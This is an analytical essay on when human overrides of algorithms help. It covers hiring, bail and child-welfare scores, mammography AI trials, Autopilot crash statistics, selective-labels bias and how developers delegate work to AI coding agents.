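In this study, an exception means hiring someone while rejecting an applicant with a better colour. To compare managers who had different applicants, the researchers divided each manager's number of exceptions by the largest number possible. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The yellow was chosen over two rejected greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, the maximum, so the manager's exception rate is one third. The average rate in the data was 22 percent.

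Managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. If they had made exceptions only when an interview revealed something the test missed, their hires should have stayed longer. In the firms that recorded output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that these managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher productivity.

The data don't include job offers, which weakens the result. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one turned the job down would appear to have made an exception. The researchers compared managers at the same location to reduce this problem, but a manager with an unpopular shift to fill could still appear to make more exceptions than a colleague.

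The finding also doesn't fully hold in the courts, where judges who often overrode the algorithm performed about as well as those who seldom did. Override counts may therefore identify poor decision-makers in one organisation but not in another.

### When the score itself is wrong

The strongest support for human discretion comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that predicts how likely the child is to enter care or be reported again. If the predicted risk of entering care is high enough, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

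For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool displayed scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later recalculated the scores workers should have seen in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated nearly 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30 percent of the others. Of the families they visited, investigators opened a case for more than half in the first group and 15 percent in the second.

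Workers also resisted some false alarms. They investigated 66 percent of all reports that the tool flagged as needing a supervisor's approval to close, but only 57 percent of those it flagged by mistake.

In a longer analysis under the same title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) were more cautious about false alarms. They found strong evidence that workers caught scores that were too low, but only weak evidence, from 41 reports, of automation bias when the tool wrongly required a supervisor's approval. The fault also didn't affect reports at random, so workers may have been responding to real differences between families rather than noticing that a score looked odd.

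The workers could still hear the call and open the county's original records, which were correct. Many had learned the job before the tool existed and knew how to read those records. They could recover roughly the score that a working tool would have shown. This doesn't mean they could improve on a correct score, which the bail judges mostly failed to do. The difference hardly matters to the families, but it limits what the study can prove about discretion.

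People don't always override a tool that has gone wrong. After June 2017, the risk tool that US immigration officers used stopped recommending release for anyone. Officers became only slightly more likely to override its recommendations to detain, and supervisors became more likely to overrule the officers who did. Officials had changed this tool on purpose, so officers may have read the new recommendations as orders. A caseworker who sees zeros in place of a family's history has no such reason to defer to the tool.

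According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges in Maryland tended to follow mistakenly lenient sentencing recommendations for violent offences but discount those that were too harsh. People checking a system may correct its errors in one direction and accept them in the other.

### A trial with children's health as the outcome

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, used hospital records to study how children fared when workers closed a report, which Allegheny County's records could not show. In their Colorado trial, teams of about five child-welfare workers discussed each report and chose whether to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 reports, and the researchers randomly selected the ones for which teams could consult an algorithm's score. Teams with access consulted it in at least 73 percent of decisions.

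Children in the group whose workers had access to the algorithm's score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. The workers investigated no more of the high-scoring children than before, but more of the children who would otherwise have come to harm, so following the score does not explain the result.

The score predicted whether a child would enter foster care, but the workers needed to know whether an investigation would help. A high-risk family may already have all the help an investigation could bring, while a visit to a lower-risk family might prevent an injury. Meeting notes suggest that access to the score led workers to talk more about family structure and recent changes at home. The gains were largest for complex reports, including those workers said they were unsure about.

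The fall in injuries is encouraging for the idea that people should keep difficult cases if they have help. But the trial compared workers who had the algorithm's score with workers who didn't. Letting the algorithm decide alone would have been illegal and impractical, so Grimon and Mills estimated its results. They conclude that workers with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone. Unlike the fall in injuries, this conclusion rests on modelling.

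In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers paid attention to extreme scores but disregarded those in the middle of the range. This seems sensible, since a middling score provides little information, and the AI's uncertain estimates likewise added almost nothing in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. It also means that people may be deciding the middle cases more or less alone, even though the files show a score for each of them.

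### Following advice that fits a stereotype

The argument for letting people override algorithms because they have information the algorithm lacks is weaker if they accept or reject advice depending on who it is about. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for one form of this, in which people follow advice that matches a stereotype and give other advice less weight.

In three experiments, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Citizens in the first experiment showed no sign of automation bias, as they were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction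 came from an algorithm or a person.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to bias. That is plausible, but they had no comparable group from before the scandal, and officials may differ from other citizens in many ways. The evidence for selective adherence in these experiments therefore comes from one sample of citizens.

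*'Just like I thought'* describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers trusted and followed recommendations from a mock predictive policing system when these agreed with their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations didn't change the officers' trust. Officers who behave this way could reject a faulty system's recommendations when they thought these were wrong, but the system's recommendations would be unlikely to correct the officers' own mistakes.

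Records of real decisions give mixed evidence on whether human discretion reduces racial disparities. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Allegheny County, workers using the tool investigated 62 percent of reports involving Black children and 53 percent of other reports. Fogliato and colleagues calculate that the tool alone, investigating the same number of reports, would have chosen 66 percent of those involving Black children and 51 percent of the others. Human discretion narrowed the gap from 15 percentage points to 9, though the gap had also been 9 points before the county introduced the tool.

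### When an override is likely to help

Extra information alone did not make overrides successful in these settings. Hiring managers had interviews that the test didn't include, and the exceptions they made to its recommendations still turned out badly. The hotline workers' extra information was better because it was directly about the family, and they could use it to check the inputs behind the score. Most bail judges had only a few additional lines in a report and a few minutes to consider them, and they overreacted to what they read.

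Whether people can improve on an algorithm also depends on the kind of error it makes. A person with the original records can spot that a family's history is missing, but will find it much harder to tell which of 100 people with the same correctly calculated score will miss a court date. People can also help when a score predicts something slightly different from what the organisation wants to know. In Colorado, for example, the workers wanted to know which families an investigation would help. The bail algorithm left less room for this kind of help because it predicted exactly what the law required judges to consider.

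Feedback might improve some overrides. When a released defendant commits a serious crime, the new case usually goes to a different judge, so bail judges may seldom learn what happened to the people they released. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges about released defendants who later committed misconduct, including details that the algorithm doesn't use. This could help judges learn which details are worth noticing, but they would still learn nothing about people they had wrongly kept in jail.

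A ban on overrides would have improved the average bail decision, but it would also have removed the advantage of the best judges. Restricting only the judges who override most often would not have targeted the weak ones. Weak judges can be identified by their results, but this requires many cases per judge and nearly random assignment of cases, and most organisations have neither.

### Cases that nobody examined closely

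The bail judges followed 88 percent of recommendations to release. Some of these decisions may have followed a careful reading of the report and others a glance at the score, but both look the same in the court's data. A count of overrides also misses the harm from selective adherence, which occurs when someone accepts bad advice.

A caseworker whose overrides are mostly right can therefore still miss many errors. Suppose an algorithm gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. A caseworker looks closely at 200 cases that seem unusual, including 40 that the algorithm got wrong, and overrides 35 decisions, 30 of them correctly. An auditor who checked every override would find that 86 percent were right. But the other 800 cases contain 60 errors, and the auditor's figure would be the same if they contained 10 or 200.

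Some of these errors come to light later. Grimon and Mills calculate that most children in California whose maltreatment was first confirmed between 2014 and 2019 had appeared in an earlier report that nobody investigated. Other families never come to the agency's attention again. To estimate how many of them needed help, investigators would have to audit a sample of closed reports and visit some families that neither the workers nor the score had given them reason to suspect.

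## Breast screening records and the missing evidence on retained cases

When an organisation wants to automate more, the machine's record on the cases operators handed over can be badly misleading, even if every figure is correct.

Suppose an operator and a machine share 1,000 cases, of which 800 are routine and 200 are hard. The machine errs on 1 percent of routine cases and 15 percent of hard ones, while the operator errs on 2 percent and 10 percent, respectively. The operator hands over 760 routine cases and 40 hard ones, and keeps the rest.

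| | Routine cases | Hard cases | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, on the cases it received | 760 | 40 | 13.6 | 1.7% |
| Operator, on the cases they kept | 40 | 160 | 16.8 | 8.4% |
| Machine, if it decided everything | 800 | 200 | 38 | 3.8% |
| Operator, if they decided everything | 800 | 200 | 36 | 3.6% |

The organisation sees only the first two rows, in which the operator errs about five times as often as the machine. But the operator would do slightly better than the machine on the full load, and would make a third fewer errors on hard cases. The operator also divides the work well. Together, the two make about 30 errors, and the best possible division, with every routine case going to the machine and every hard one to the operator, would produce 28. The record is misleading because the better the operator is at spotting cases the machine would get wrong, the fewer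 of those cases the machine receives.

Suppose the operator then leaves, and the organisation automates the 160 hard cases the operator used to keep. An error rate of 1.7 percent would mean about 3 errors in these cases, but the machine will make 24, which is 8 more than the operator would have made.

This is the selective labels problem, which also affects the bail records. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives lending and hiring as examples, since a bank learns whether someone repays only if it makes the loan, and a firm sees how someone performs only if it hires them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on such data estimates how likely an outcome is only among people whom a human had already judged favourably. Similarly, the 1.7 percent is the machine's error rate only on cases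 that this operator was willing to hand over.

The organisation could make a better estimate if someone had recorded which cases were hard. The machine got 6 of its 40 hard cases wrong, or 15 percent. Applying that rate to the 160 hard cases the operator kept gives 24 errors, which is the correct number. This works only if the record includes whatever led the operator to keep a case and the operator hands over at least some cases of every kind. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes both conditions to get an exact estimate from data of this kind.

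Either condition can easily fail. An operator might hand over only the hard cases that look fairly straightforward, and the machine's results on those would be weak evidence about the other 160. If the operator kept all 200 hard cases, there would be no machine results on hard cases. Even if both conditions hold, the sample may be small. Six errors in 40 cases are compatible with a true error rate of about 6 to 30 percent.

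### Radiologists who chose examination by examination

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the German PRAIM study, which covered 461,818 women aged 50 to 69, screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either found something suspicious, a consensus conference of radiologists decided whether to recall her for more tests.

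For each examination, each radiologist could use either their ordinary software or a viewer with AI made by the German company Vara. The AI tagged an examination as normal if it rated cancer very unlikely. As a safety net, if a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

A person still made every decision, so this was not full delegation. But radiologists chose which examinations to read with the AI's help, and that choice affects the data in the same way as selective delegation. Eisemann and colleagues put an examination in the AI group if at least one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer for their report. This gave 260,739 women in the AI group and 201,079 in the control group.

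The researchers had planned a simpler analysis, but they learned from feedback sessions during the study that some radiologists were sorting their work by the AI's tags, which they could see before opening an examination. These radiologists read all the normal-tagged examinations in the AI viewer, then switched to their other software for the rest. As a result, the AI group had a higher share of normal-tagged examinations (59.4 percent) than the control group (53.3 percent).

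The reasons Eisemann and colleagues give mostly concern the viewing software rather than distrust of the AI. The AI viewer had a tab that lined up the normal examinations for quick reading. Suspicious examinations were more likely to go to a consensus conference, where the radiologists' annotations displayed properly only if everyone had used the same viewer. For part of the study, the AI viewer also lacked synchronised zoom, which enlarges all four images at once and helps with suspicious cases.

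Some radiologists kept the examinations that were harder for the machine, partly because their old software was better suited to difficult work. The Maastricht controllers took flights back for a similar reason when the computer couldn't issue direct routes.

The overall tendency was also fairly weak. At least one radiologist used the AI viewer for 59 percent of the examinations that the AI tagged as normal and 53 percent of the others. Calling the others "hard" is also an overstatement, because fewer than 2 percent of them led to a cancer diagnosis.

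### Correcting for the choice

Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group, a difference of about 8 percent. This comparison is biased against the AI group because the control group contained more examinations likely to show cancer. The study's counts are detailed enough to allow a simple correction for this imbalance.

| Cancers found per 1,000 women | AI viewer used | AI viewer not used |
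|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal by the AI | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Not tagged normal | 15.7 | 12.5 |
| All women, as recorded | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| All women, if both groups had the same share of normal tags | 6.9 | 5.6 |

Eisemann and colleagues' own estimates are 6.7 and 5.7. They also had to allow for differences between radiologists, since some pairs rarely used the AI viewer and others usually did. They tried several statistical methods on simulated data with the same bias, and only one gave unbiased results with enough power to detect an effect.

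That method uses propensity scores. A propensity score is the estimated chance that a case ends up in a particular group, given what the record contains about it. In PRAIM, it was the chance that someone would read an examination with the AI viewer, given which radiologists were on duty for it and whether the AI had tagged it as normal. Overlap weighting then counts each examination in proportion to its chance of having landed in the opposite group. An examination that was almost certain to be read with the AI viewer, and was, therefore counts for very little, while one that was about equally likely to be read with or without it counts for much more.

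The 1,000-case example shows why this weighting helps. A routine case has a 95 percent chance of going to the machine, so each of the machine's 760 routine cases counts as 0.05 of a case, and each of the operator's 40 counts as 0.95. Each side then has a weighted total of 38 routine cases and 32 hard ones. With the same mix of cases, the machine's error rate is 7.4 percent and the operator's is 5.7 percent, which correctly ranks the operator as more accurate.

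On the full load, the machine would err on 3.8 percent of cases and the operator on 3.6 percent. The weighted figures differ from these because hard cases make up a fifth of the full load but nearly half of the weighted total. The PRAIM estimates likewise describe mainly the examinations read by radiologists who used both viewers, and pairs who always or never used the AI barely affect them. Overlap weighting can't fill a coverage gap, because it gives zero weight to any kind of case that operators always keep.

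*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* suggests training a machine on such cases by treating the experts' verdict as correct wherever they consistently agree. This would teach the machine to imitate the experts, but it wouldn't show whether they were wrong.

The correction also removed an apparent increase in recalls in the AI group. Before the correction, radiologists recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.4 in the control group. Afterward, the figures were 37.4 and 38.3. The AI's tags can't explain this change, because the AI group had more normal examinations and should have had fewer recalls. Presumably the radiologists who used the AI viewer most also tended to recall more women.

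### How far to trust the corrected figures

The adjusted increase in detection is 17.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 5.7 to 30.8 percent). To check for remaining bias, Eisemann and colleagues repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI, keeping the model's other assumptions. A placebo can't help anyone find cancer, so the estimated effect should be close to zero if the method is sound, and it was 0.8 percent.

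That is reassuring, but the interval around the estimate ran from −9.9 to 11.6 percent, and a leftover bias of 10 percent would account for more than half of the measured benefit. A placebo check may also miss unrecorded reasons for choosing a viewer. For example, a radiologist might open an examination, see something worrying and switch to the other software. This habit would put more cancers in the control group and make the AI look less useful than it was, but other habits could have the opposite effect. At least one author is also affiliated with Vara.

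The safety net provides evidence that doesn't depend on the weighting. In the AI group, radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The researchers count these as cancers that radiologists would otherwise have missed. They amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the estimated overall gain of 1.0, so the gain is probably not mostly a statistical artefact.

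The normal tags may have led radiologists to miss a small number of cancers. If radiologists in the AI group had found cancer in normal-tagged examinations as often as the control group did, they would have found about 36 cancers there instead of 20. Chance could nearly explain a gap of that size, and the two groups of radiologists differed. But automation bias would produce the same pattern, and radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on normal-tagged examinations and 67 seconds on the others. Even if the tags did cause these misses, the safety net helped radiologists find many more cancers than the tags caused them to miss.

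### What the AI's unseen answers could and couldn't show

These corrections were possible because Vara's system computed a prediction for every woman, whichever viewer her radiologists used. For the control group, this was close to a shadow run, because the safety-net alerts stayed hidden, although some radiologists had seen the normal tags in their list. Without the predictions, nobody would have known that the control group had fewer normal examinations, and the 8 percent difference, less than half the corrected estimate, might have stood as the result.

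Radiologists in the control group also found 25 cancers in examinations that the AI had tagged as normal. The tags in the list were the AI's only influence on those readings, so the readings are a fair test of what the AI would have missed if it had dismissed those examinations on its own.

A shadow run is much less informative about the AI's alerts. The AI rated 3,140 control examinations suspicious enough for an alert, but no radiologist saw those alerts. In the AI group, 3,959 such examinations led to 204 additional cancer diagnoses. At the same rate, the control group's alerts would have led to about 160. But that estimate assumes that radiologists who had chosen not to use the AI viewer would have accepted its alerts as often as those who used it. And if a woman was not recalled, there was no biopsy to show whether the AI was right about her.

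A shadow run can show that the machine missed something a person found, but it can't show whether an alarm was right if nobody acted on it. Showing radiologists the alarm doesn't fully solve this. Those in the AI group rejected 1,156 alerts, and Eisemann and colleagues don't yet know how many of the women involved had cancer. They plan to look again after two to three years, when some missed cancers will have come to light.

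More than half of the additional cancers found in PRAIM were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, which might never have become dangerous. Detection of these rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while detection of invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could have been due to chance. A biopsy can confirm that the AI was right about such cells without showing that acting on the finding helped the woman.

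Eisemann and colleagues also used the predictions to estimate what would happen if nobody read the normal-tagged examinations. Detection would still be 16.7 percent higher than in the control group, and recalls would be 15 percent lower. The researchers excluded whatever radiologists had found in those examinations and assumed that radiologists would read the rest exactly as before. That assumption is questionable because cancer would be more than twice as common in the remaining examinations, which could change how radiologists read them.

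A clinic can learn about an AI's alarms by following them up. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the ScreenTrustCAD study did this. Radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the AI's results, and any examination that the AI scored above a set level went to the consensus conference, even if no radiologist had flagged it. This shows what happens when a clinic follows up the AI's flags, at least for the women whom the conference then recalled. An audit sample would extend this follow-up to examinations that neither the AI nor the radiologists flagged.

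### The Swedish trial that randomised women

The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists, so comparing the groups did not require modeling anyone's reasons for choosing one or the other. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results for 105,934 women.

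In the AI group, a fixed rule determined how many radiologists read each examination. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The rule concentrated human attention on the examinations with the highest risk score, and radiologists couldn't reserve particular examinations for reading without AI.

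| | AI-supported | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates in the first row are from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports a 44 percent reduction in reading work.

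Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They fill in some of the missing outcomes. A woman who was not recalled has no biopsy result, but if she had a growing tumour, it is likely to show up later. The rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower in the AI group than in the other group. Gommers and colleagues concluded that AI-supported screening was no worse by this measure, but the trial was too small to show that the reduction was real.

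Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers, both screen-detected and interval, that screening found. It could rise just because the AI found more harmless tumours, which add to the number found without reducing the number missed. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for those still in the ducts.

Randomisation makes MASAI stronger evidence than PRAIM that AI support can improve screening. But the trial tested all of the AI support together, so its results don't separate the benefit of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images. They also don't show how the AI would have performed alone on the low-scoring examinations, because a radiologist still read every one. And because the score divided the work without input from the radiologists, we can't tell from MASAI whether they would have divided it better or worse. PRAIM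 is better evidence of what people do with a free choice, though its researchers had to work much harder to learn anything about the AI from it.

In a meta-analysis, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) pooled five studies without random assignment, including PRAIM, and found that detection was 22 percent higher with AI. The pooled estimate from three randomised or paired trials was 13 percent, with a much wider margin of error. They call this difference "the pattern confounding would produce", meaning that the groups in the non-randomised studies may have differed in ways other than the use of AI.

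That is a sensible warning for the field, but it applies poorly to PRAIM. The selection its researchers found made the AI look worse, and their corrected estimate of 17.6 percent is well below MASAI's 29 percent. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different AI systems in different countries, but it gives no sign that the radiologists' choices inflated PRAIM's result.

### Driver assistance on easier roads

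Drivers also choose when to hand over control, and crash statistics usually lack random assignment or a record of what the system would have done while it was off. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch the road. Tesla's quarterly safety reports from July 2018 to March 2021 implied that its cars crashed 43 percent less often per mile with Autopilot on than with only safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

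*Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) adjusted these figures for road type. In a study of drivers' everyday trips, 93 percent of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour, compared with 30 percent of miles driven manually. A larger US study found that crashes were about twice as common per mile on non-freeway roads as on freeways. With those figures, the difference in roads would make Autopilot's crash rate about 37 percent lower than that of manual driving, even if the system had no effect on safety.

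After this adjustment, the 43 percent advantage shrank to an average of 10 percent, and in two of the eleven quarters the adjusted crash rate was higher with Autopilot on. Goodall's estimate is rough, because the mileage split came from only 28 cars, which made many of their trips around Boston, and he had to assume that Tesla drivers' crash risk varied by road as other drivers' did. But the direction of the correction is hard to dispute, and it is the opposite of PRAIM's. The automation received the easier work in both cases, which made Autopilot look safer because there were fewer crashes, but made the screening AI look less useful because there were fewer cancers to find.

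How easy a mile is to drive depends on more than road type. Goodall notes that drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or leave a freeway, when crashes are more likely. Tesla counts a crash against the system if it was on within the previous five seconds. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, argues that this is too short because drivers can take longer to respond to an unexpected danger, and points out that the US regulator's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. He makes a similar point about weather and light. Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), reportedly turns off in sun glare, leaving the driver to handle a stretch of road that is dangerous for anyone.

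Tesla has since published figures by road type in *Article 39*, a collection of statistics for European regulators. In 2025, highways made up 63 percent of the newer system's North American miles, compared with 46 percent of miles driven manually in Teslas with active safety features. Local access roads, such as residential streets, made up 4 percent of the system's miles and 11 percent of the manual miles. Within each type of road, major collisions were 40 to 69 percent less common with the system on. This comparison is fairer than the old one, but Tesla acknowledges that it doesn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, and that drivers' choices of when to use the system could affect the result.

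Crash rates on roads where drivers seldom use a system can show how much such differences matter. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, compared Nissan Rogues that had a partial automation system with Rogues that had only automatic emergency braking. On limited-access roads, for which Nissan designed the system, the cars with partial automation had 26 percent fewer rear-end crashes per mile. They had 43 percent fewer on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, where drivers would rarely have the system on.

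This resembles PRAIM's placebo check, but here the apparent benefit remained. Something else about the cars or their drivers must explain at least part of it. IIHS (2024), the US insurance institute where Cicchino works, suggests headlights as an explanation, because Rogues with the system were more likely to have good ones. This study can't rule out that newer systems are more effective.

Regulators don't have the data to make such corrections. In a letter to the US road-safety regulator, Senator Markey's office (2026) complains that companies have to report crashes but not how many miles their systems drove. The office asks the regulator to require companies to report mileage, road type and operating conditions. Those figures would allow an adjustment like Goodall's for every manufacturer, though they wouldn't show how a system would have handled the moments when drivers took over.

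## What users of AI coding agents hand over and what they keep

Companies that make AI coding agents have far more detailed records of delegation than carmakers publish. A coding agent is an AI system that can read a project's files, write code and run commands on the user's computer. Users can give it a whole task, decide some of the steps themselves or write the code by hand. The company can log every request, action and interruption.

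In August 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them (Anthropic, 2025). On average, they used Claude in 59 percent of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20 percent of it.

Users tended to hand over tasks that were easy to check, low-stakes, self-contained or dull. They kept high-level design and strategy, which often depended on "taste" or on knowing the organisation. They also kept some work that wasn't difficult. One person usually didn't bother using Claude for tasks that would take less than ten minutes, and another was less likely to use it the more exciting the task was.

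These people knew the tool unusually well, and their answers to their employer weren't anonymous. Still, *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), an independent study based on 13 field observations and 99 survey responses, found a similar division. The experienced developers it studied gave agents straightforward, repetitive work and kept complex tasks and core business logic for themselves.

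The boundary between what users hand over and what they keep was already moving between February and August 2025, when the share of Claude Code sessions at Anthropic that involved design or planning rose from 1 to 10 percent. Staff also estimated that nobody would otherwise have done 27 percent of Claude's work, such as small tools and extra documentation. Leaving that out would lower Claude's share of their work from 59 percent to roughly 51. Claude's share can therefore grow even if people keep doing everything they did before.

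### What makes work easy to check

Under the basic allocation rule, the effort of checking counts against delegating, so it makes sense to delegate work that is easy to check. One engineer in the survey found Claude best for work that took much less effort to check than to do. Software suits this because a developer can run a program and see whether it works. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort, which could slow the growth of trust. Coding may therefore be a poor guide to how much people in those fields will delegate.

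How easy a task is to check also depends on who is checking. Anthropic's staff disagreed about whether to use Claude for work inside or outside their expertise, and some gave it unfamiliar work as long as the work seemed simple. But a security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", with a problem that only someone experienced would notice. People may think unfamiliar work is easy to check because they don't know what could be wrong with it.

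For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs, and traced which lines of the finished code came from the agent. In 41 percent of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the code that the developer saved to the project. In another 25 percent, the developer wrote all of it and used the agent for other things, such as explaining existing code. This split is close to the all-or-nothing pattern in Huang and colleagues' model of delegation.

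A security scanner found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines in the sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything, compared with 0.15 where the agent and developer shared the writing and 0.12 where the developer wrote everything. Running a program usually reveals a broken feature but not a security flaw, so work that looks easy to check may be easy to check only for whether it runs.

The difference may partly reflect what people chose to delegate, as it may for crash rates with Autopilot on and off. Developers may have given the agent the kinds of programs in which such flaws are common.

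Developers also keep work for reasons that have little to do with who would make fewer errors. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 59 percent said they worked without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38 percent when correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. Both reasons fit the basic rule, since they depend on whether doing the task would take less time or effort than supervising the agent. But 51 percent kept work because they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. These developers may keep a task that the agent would do better today so that they can better judge its work later.

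### Larger tasks, with people doing most of the planning

The tasks people delegate have quickly grown larger since that first survey. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied the use of Codex, a coding agent made by OpenAI, where most of the team worked. They had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of users with personal accounts who delegated at least one task of eight hours or more rose from 2.1 to 25.6 percent. Users also tended to make their largest requests first, and the opening request of a session was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work.

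It's getting difficult to maintain that people keep the hardest tasks for themselves, if "hardest" means longest. But OpenAI can see only the work that people bring to its products. A developer who delegates one day-long task a month might still do the other long ones by hand, and those would not appear in any log of requests. The share of all programming that people hand to coding agents is unknown.

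Users have kept more of the planning than of the execution. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished, while execution decisions were about which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions.

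This resembles how Maastricht controllers kept a phase of a flight and gave the computer the rest. But users have to make some planning decisions, even if they would happily leave them all to Claude, because an agent does nothing until someone tells it what they want. The figures also give every decision equal weight, although a user who picks the overall design and leaves ten details to the agent may have kept the only decision that mattered.

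In sessions where the user seemed to be an expert in the task, Claude took about 12 actions per prompt, compared with five for novices. Part of this difference may be circular, because the model judged expertise from the same conversation, including how precisely the user gave directions. But it suggests that people who know a subject well don't necessarily do more of the work themselves. They may be able to delegate more because they can state what they want and recognise when they haven't got it.

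### From approving each action to watching

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, though users could let it act without asking. In its February 2026 usage study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the work that follows one instruction), compared with 5 percent for new users.

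Anthropic's explanation is that users shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent as it runs. A user who approves each action, a "gate" in Baum and Laux's terms, can stop the agent by refusing, so they have little need to interrupt it. A user who lets the agent run, a "switch", has to watch it and step in.

A rough calculation suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Suppose people interrupt at one fixed rate in sessions where they approve everything automatically and at another in sessions where they don't, and that both kinds of session have the same number of turns. To produce the whole rise from 5 to 9 percent, they would have to interrupt 21 percent of turns in the sessions with automatic approval and 1 percent in the others. Such a large difference is possible, but experienced users probably also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks or have learned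 to spot trouble early. People who dislike the tool may also stop using it long before their 750th session.

The same study looked at actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. It found signs of human involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. So people were less involved in the individual steps of hard tasks, the opposite of what we would expect if operators kept the hardest cases for themselves. This is probably because complex tasks have too many steps for anyone to approve one by one. The person may still have chosen the goal and checked the result, but the record of a single action might not show either.

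Independent data show a somewhat different pattern of human intervention. Baumann and colleagues found that developers interrupted Claude Code in 4.5 percent of turns, but corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 percent of their prompts. Most human correction therefore came after the agent had stopped. That is usually good enough for code, which developers can change before release, but it can't prevent an agent from deleting a database.

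The open-source sessions also differed from Anthropic's findings on how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and that it paused even more often on complex tasks. In the open-source sessions, the agent asked for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns, less often than people interrupted it. The two groups of users may differ, but a developer shouldn't count on the agent to recognize when it needs a person.

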